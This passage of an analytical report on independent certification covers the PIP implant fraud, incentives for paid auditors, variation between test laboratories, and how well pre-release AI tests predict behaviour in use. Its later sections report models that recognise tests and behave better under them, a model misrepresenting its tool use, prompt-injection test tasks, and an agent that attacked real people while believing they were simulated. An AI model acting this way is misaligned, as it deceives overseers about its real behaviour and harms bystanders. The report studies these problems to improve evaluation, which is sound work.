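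TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP repeatedly and looked at its documents and procedures, including the purchasing department's. The commercial court in Toulon found that the auditors announced their visits and never took an implant from the production line for analysis. They also missed a discrepancy in the purchasing records. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year.

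TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The French criminal courts did treat TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) summarises the main European ruling, which arose from a German patient's claim. Under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left national law to decide when a notified body that failed to do so owed patients compensation.

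French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The Toulon court found it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the judgment, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal in 2018, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The Paris court then found the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted the claims of 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected the claims of 6,205 others whose papers did not show that they had the certified model.

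In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled that the mismatch between gel purchases and production was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it partly quashed the Aix appeal court's judgment as self-contradictory. The Aix judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the liability was now definitively confirmed. TÜV Rheinland called the decisions "another step in the dispute" and pointed out that the Lyon appeal court would have to rehear the case. The newspaper was right about the missed warning sign but overstated how final the ruling was.

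The PIP implant fraud is weak evidence about the effect of paying certifiers, though critics of paid certification often cite it. The judges considered what the auditors should have checked, and a state-salaried auditor who announced every visit and tested no implants could also have missed the fraud. A commercial certifier does have less reason to look for problems at a client's factory, but it is unknown how much this affected TÜV Rheinland's auditors.

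### Remedies and the weaknesses they address

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | The client pays more for a pass | The client can hire someone else next time |
| Assignment by a public pool | The client shops for a lenient evaluator | Those who run the pool may have favourites |
| Rotation | The evaluator grows close to a long-standing client | The next evaluator also wants to be chosen |
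| Re-testing | Nobody notices false or careless reports | Someone must be able to repeat the test, and act on the result |
| Disclosure of ties | Readers do not know about a conflict of interest | The conflict itself |
| Liability | The evaluator bears none of the harm from its mistakes | Claims are slow, and victims must prove fault |

California's SB 813 bans state-designated auditors from charging fees that depend on the result. Such a ban is sensible and easy to impose, but auditors still have an incentive to be lenient to keep the client. Suppose an auditor makes £10,000 on each yearly audit of the triage tool and hopes to do five more. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 60%, that report costs the auditor an expected £25,000, even though this year's fee is fixed.

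Rotation limits how long an evaluator works for the same client, but it didn't stop auditors in Gujarat from falsifying readings. Under the state's old system, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certification for false reports. Rotation is also expensive where an evaluator needs months to understand a client, as it might at a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings an auditor should stay for longer than a year.

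Re-testing deters false reports only if being caught costs the evaluator enough. If an evaluator gains £25,000 from a false report and one report in five is re-tested, the penalty must exceed £125,000, assuming the second test always reveals a false result. If the second test reveals only half of the false results, the penalty must exceed £250,000. Few AI evaluators could pay that, but losing accreditation might cost a busy one as much.

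Desai observes that the White House accord does not define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, and proposes that assessors disclose their commercial ties before starting and submit to an independent quality review. Such disclosures are useful to readers who can choose a different supplier, and a hospital comparing two triage tools could use them. Disclosure alone helps the public less with a frontier model, because the public cannot choose another evaluator.

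Liability gives an evaluator a reason to look more carefully, but it can work slowly. The PIP claims were still in the courts in 2023, 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. TÜV Rheinland is also large enough to pay damages, whereas a single claim could bankrupt a laboratory with three employees. The threat of being sued might therefore drive small evaluators out of the market or encourage them to write reports too vague to sue over.

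The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It calls for a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors through a neutral procedure. Developers would still pay for the audits but could not choose their auditors. The fees would also help new audit firms start, which matters because a pool of only three qualified firms would offer little choice.

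Like the Gujarat reform, the clearinghouse would assign auditors and fund them centrally. But Gujarat's factories could not choose whether the new rules applied to them. A developer that expects a bad report could decline to join an opt-in scheme, much as employers in New York can decide that the hiring law does not cover their tools. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory, or buyers could refuse products from developers that stay out.

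Political control is a harder problem. In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so they want government to oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But a government could also pressure the officials who assign the auditors. Choosing auditors by lot from a published list would make that more difficult.

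### What carries over to AI

The most transferable finding from Gujarat is that the same audit firms reported more honestly under different terms, without a new ethics code or training. AI evaluators who depend on repeat business face a similar temptation to misreport. The effect may well be smaller in AI, because Gujarat's auditors were cheating on a large scale in a market where the usual price did not cover the cost of the work, and nothing comparable is known about accredited AI laboratories.

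An AI evaluator can also favour a client in ways that are harder to detect than a made-up pollution reading. A pollution auditor measures a named substance against a legal limit, and an engineer can return within days to measure it again. Someone evaluating a language model often chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the wording of the conclusion. A lenient evaluator could choose an easy test, run it properly and report the result truthfully. Anyone checking the evaluation would then have to review the choice of test as well as repeat the test.

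Frontier developers may influence evaluators more through access than through payment. OpenAI, for example, pays Transluce no fee but controls its access. An evaluator may avoid offending the developer for fear of losing access, and a central fund would not change that. Who chooses such evaluators probably matters more than who pays them. Gujarat's factories also answered to a regulator that could close them, whereas most AI developers can carry on after an unfavourable report.

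A trial could separate the effect of choosing the evaluator from the effect of paying it. A health ministry or a large group of buyers might recruit vendors of medical AI and divide them at random into four groups. In two groups the vendor would choose its evaluator, and in the other two an official would pick one at random. Within each pair, the vendor would pay in one group and a central fund would pay in the other. Fees, access and the chance of a re-test would be the same in all four groups. A separate laboratory would then test each product on hidden cases, without seeing the first report, and the organisers would count how often evaluators had passed a product that should have failed. The organisers would have to register every evaluation at the start so that vendors could not hide unfavourable ones.

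The number of products a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose evaluators chosen by vendors wrongly pass 29% of substandard products, the rate of false readings in Gujarat, and evaluators drawn by lot wrongly pass 5%. The trial would then need about 70 substandard products to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the lottery lowered the rate only to 19%, it would need about 560. The same products could be used to compare the two ways of paying. Finding out whether payment matters only when the vendor also chooses the evaluator would take roughly four times as many. Singapore's programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, so a trial of this size would probably need several countries.

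There are too few frontier developers for such a trial. Instead, each developer could let two evaluators test the same model, one it chose and one picked at random. Both would have the same access, and neither would see the other's drafts. Even a few pairs of reports would show whether the chosen evaluators tended to examine narrower questions or reach milder conclusions. Developers would first have to give access to people they had not approved, which OpenAI's terms with Transluce do not allow.

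## How repeatable and predictive are the results?

Payment may influence an evaluator's results, but honest evaluators can also reach different results on the same model because they choose different tasks, settings and scorers, and because a language model's outputs vary from run to run. Anyone comparing two evaluators' reports needs to know how large such differences normally are. Even if the reports agree, both evaluators could be wrong about how the model behaves once people use it.

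### Comparisons between laboratories

Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability, how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, how closely they agree when different laboratories do the test. The spread of results from several laboratories has two parts:

variance of all results = variance within laboratories + variance between laboratories

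Suppose eight laboratories each test the triage tool on 400 urgent notes of their own. If the tool's recall is 97%, chance differences between the samples of notes would give the results a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the results have a standard deviation of 2 points, differences between the laboratories, such as how their clinicians label notes, must contribute variation with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A confidence interval calculated from one laboratory's notes leaves out this variation, and would have to be more than twice as wide to include it.

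Accreditation bodies rely on proficiency testing to find such differences. An organiser sends the same item to many laboratories, such as a blood sample with a known sugar level, and gives each a score:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation that the organiser allows

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a laboratory that scores 3 or above, or −3 or below, has to find out what went wrong. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others only where suitable comparisons are available. No regular proficiency scheme for AI testing laboratories seems to exist, so a laboratory can gain accreditation without having taken part in one.

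Medicine has a scheme that looks similar, called PERFORMS, which grades the people who read mammograms. Researchers have also used it to grade software. Radiology Business reports that on 120 examinations an AI program had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77%, compared with averages of 90% and 76% for 552 human readers. Because PERFORMS tests the reader, it would not show whether two laboratories get the same results when testing the same program.

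Distributing the test item would be easy in a proficiency test for AI, because software can be copied exactly and does not degrade in transit. Setting the reference value is harder. If the organiser sends every laboratory the same labelled notes, the comparison checks little more than their arithmetic and settings. Having each laboratory collect its own notes would cover the choices that matter most, but then nobody knows the right answer, and the organiser has to use something like the average of all the results.

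### The joint testing exercises

The nearest thing to such a comparison for generative models is a series of exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on a single model described in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, before the network first met in San Francisco in 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also contributed, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across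 Global Languages* (2025) presented this second exercise in Paris in February 2025.

The third exercise covered agents and had two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The first tested two unnamed models, a larger closed one (A) and a smaller open one (B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but ambiguous, such as a request to send a document when two contacts had the same name.

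Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. These low rates partly reflect trouble using tools rather than dangerous behavior, because in the ambiguous tasks an agent that tried to help but could not work its tools counted as a failure. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed in a similar way.

Human annotators and two other models, acting as judges, scored the results. The better judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed the agent for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The annotators also handled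 doubtful cases differently, with some forcing a verdict and others more readily marking them as impossible to assess.

Singapore ran all the main tests in this strand, but each institute annotated the languages it knew, so a gap between French and Telugu results could come from the model, the translation or the annotators. The results also come from only one run per model and language. With 156 tasks, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way.

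The second strand provides better evidence of how settings affect results. British, EU and Australian testers gave two open models (E and F) hacking puzzles from the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, changing one setting at a time.

| Choice | Effect in the third exercise |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest of all; both models did far worse on Cybench |
| Temperature, which sets how random the output is | Model E did worse at high values; Model F hardly changed |
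| Limit on the amount of text the agent may process | Little gain beyond a million tokens (word fragments) |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one programming tool | No significant effect |

Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was steadier because its other settings restricted it to the most likely words. If so, a report needs to give those settings as well as the temperature for a second laboratory to repeat the test. South Korean testers found that temperature had no significant effect on Model A in the fraud and leakage tasks, so no general conclusion can be drawn about whether temperature affects results.

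The exercises have identified where results diverge, but they have not yet measured how much results would vary if independent laboratories each designed their own test of the same agent.

### One system, several scores

Testers in the second strand gave each puzzle ten attempts. On Intercode, which has 79 puzzles, Model F solved 45 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. To illustrate the effect on a pass rate with invented figures, we can assume that the model always solved 25 of the other puzzles, never solved the remaining nine, and had a 60% chance of solving each of the 45 on any attempt.

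The model would then solve an average of 52 puzzles per run, or 66%, but 95% of runs would score between about 58% and 73%. If the pass mark were 65%, the model would pass about 56% of the time, even if the model, puzzles and laboratory stayed the same. Averaging ten runs would narrow the range to about 63% to 68%, which still includes the pass mark.

Two laboratories with identical data from the ten attempts could also publish quite different results, depending on how they score them. The model solved 66% of puzzles on an average attempt, 89% at least once and 32% every time. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 32% figure to a hospital that needs the right dose whenever someone asks.

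Lowering the temperature does not completely remove the problem. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on verifying AI development, the chips that run these models may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. In a long answer, one changed word can alter everything that follows.

### From the test to the hospital and the street

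A result that every laboratory can repeat may still fail to predict performance in use. The standard example is a program from the American medical-records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

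In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had or developed sepsis.

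Much of the gap came from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis set in. When they also included scores from the next three hours, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and the program's score can reflect the suspicion behind those orders. An accredited laboratory that used the looser rule might well have confirmed Epic's figures. An independent test would have helped the hospitals only if it also checked whether the warning came early enough to be useful.

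Results were better in a more recent field study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025), which followed 463,094 women in the German breast-screening programme. Radiologists who used an AI program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. An earlier study on stored mammograms had predicted a similar improvement. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

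Live face recognition in London allows a rougher comparison. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software and estimated about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watch list of 10,000 faces. At a stricter setting, which the police later adopted, it found none. The force reported ten false alerts among about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, so the test gave a fair idea of how rare false alerts would be. The laboratory also found that at looser settings the software was more likely to mistake Black people for someone on the list. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, but ten cases are too few to measure a rate.

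The police don't know how many wanted people walked past undetected, so their record can't be used to check the laboratory's estimate of the detection rate. Hospitals have the same problem, because staff see every false alarm but learn of a missed case only if someone looks for it or the patient comes back.

### Changes after certification

A system's performance can change while its code stays the same. Adel and colleagues advise that training data should reflect the population a model will serve. Test data should too, but populations change. In another 2021 study, of 24 American hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Covid-19 produced many of the signs that the program used to detect sepsis. A certificate issued in 2019 would have been based on a different mix of patients.

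Makers also change the code, and an overall score can hide the effects of an update. Suppose a new version of the triage tool finds eight of the 12 urgent patients that the old one missed in the laboratory's test, but misses ten that the old one found. Its recall falls only from 97% to 96.5%, but the hospital should still want to know who the ten are. A laboratory can identify them by running both versions on the same notes, provided it has kept the notes secret. The vendor learns a little more about the notes from every retest, so the laboratory has to replace some of them from time to time.

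Regulators do not want a full assessment of every small update. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that keeps learning after its sale needs no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, and issued final guidance on its use for AI in December 2024. The maker describes the intended changes and the tests each must pass, and may then release them without a new application. This works for foreseen changes, such as retraining on more scans, but the third party is in effect judging the maker's promise to test those changes itself.

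Reassessment at fixed intervals, as under AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, may come months after a harmful update, but if only updates triggered reassessment, the pandemic would not have done so. A scheme needs both triggers, and preferably also reassessment whenever the hospital notices a fall in performance.

With a model that runs on its developer's computers, the customer may not know that anything has changed. Participants at the meeting that *AViD Workshop 2026* describes discussed three ways to prove that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested:

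- Security features in some chips can attest which model the operator has loaded. Customers then have to trust the chipmaker, and current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models.
- Cryptographic proofs can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing it. Producing them has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the answer itself.
- An outsider can rerun a sample of questions and compare the answers. This requires the same input to give the same output, and a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with the chips' inconsistencies.

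All three would tell a buyer whether an old result still applies to the model, though not whether it still applies to the patients.

### Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour

Developers of language models have started to check whether tests run before release predict how a model behaves afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts and, after release, compared them with the rates in actual use.

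The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real figures were examined. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. Across several releases, in the categories that allowed a comparison, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right in seven. This suggests that conventional safety tests provide little evidence of whether a new model will behave better in ordinary use than the last one.

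One forecast was far too low. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation's average error was no lower than if they had simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

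This is a developer's study of its own products, but outsiders can use the method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. They were far less accurate for the faults most closely linked to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, because the old conversations contain little agentic work. A third party can therefore make a rough forecast for a chatbot without the developer's help, but it still needs the developer's records to check whether the forecast was right.

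### Models that recognise tests

Conventional tests may predict poorly partly because models can tell them apart from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as a question worded like an exam. Tests built from real conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the transcripts from these simulated deployments as tests.

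That experiment measured what a model can recognise when asked, but models also bring up evaluation unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also recognise tests.

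A model may consider that it is being tested and reject the idea, or accept it and carry on as before, so the 96% does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing the effect on behavior. Its investigators examined the model's internals during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

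*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers strengthened it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line telling the models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. If a certification scheme allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would fail without the line and pass with it.

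Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the opposite direction. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. In the joint exercise, too, some agents carried out harmful tasks while remarking that the setting was simulated.

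During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model can do the same damage even if it wrongly believes it is in a test.

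For a buyer, a pass on a behavioural test means that the model behaved acceptably in conditions it probably recognised as a test. How well that result predicts behaviour in real use depends on how much the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, which varies even between successive versions of one product. Evaluators can measure this change by running the same tasks with and without cues that they are tests, and reporting both results. They can also make the tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues simulated the software tools in real coding sessions so closely that another model, asked which of two sessions was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

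This matters for agents and chatbots, especially for claims about their honesty and obedience. It doesn't affect the triage tool or the embolism program, which can't treat a note or scan differently because it is part of a test.

### Claims that testing can support now

| Claim on a certificate | Support today | Study that would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| This version found 97% of urgent cases in the laboratory's test | Good, if the laboratory fixed its plan in advance | Several laboratories test the same version, each with its own notes |
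| It will find about 97% at a particular hospital | Fair where patients and records resemble those in the test, otherwise weak | Follow-up at hospitals that supplied no test data, including a search for missed cases |
| The next version will be as good | None without a new test | Paired tests across many updates, to learn which kinds of change are harmless |
| The model can break into a practice network | Good, since it has done so | A second evaluator tries for longer with different tools |
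| The agent will rarely deceive its users | Weak | Forecasts published before release, which an outsider checks against the developer's records |

Follow-up in hospitals is the most practical of these studies, and the work it requires is easy to estimate. In the laboratory's test, the triage tool missed 12 urgent patients among the 1,372 it did not mark. If a hospital with the same mix of patients re-read 1,000 randomly chosen notes that the tool had not marked, it would probably find about nine urgent cases. That would place the tool's recall between 94% and 98%, still too wide a range to confirm that it meets the 95% requirement. The London hospital that checked its embolism program was able to re-read 107 unflagged scans. Ten hospitals that each re-read a few hundred cases to a common protocol could together determine whether the tool meets the requirement, and whether it performs worse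 at some hospitals than at others.
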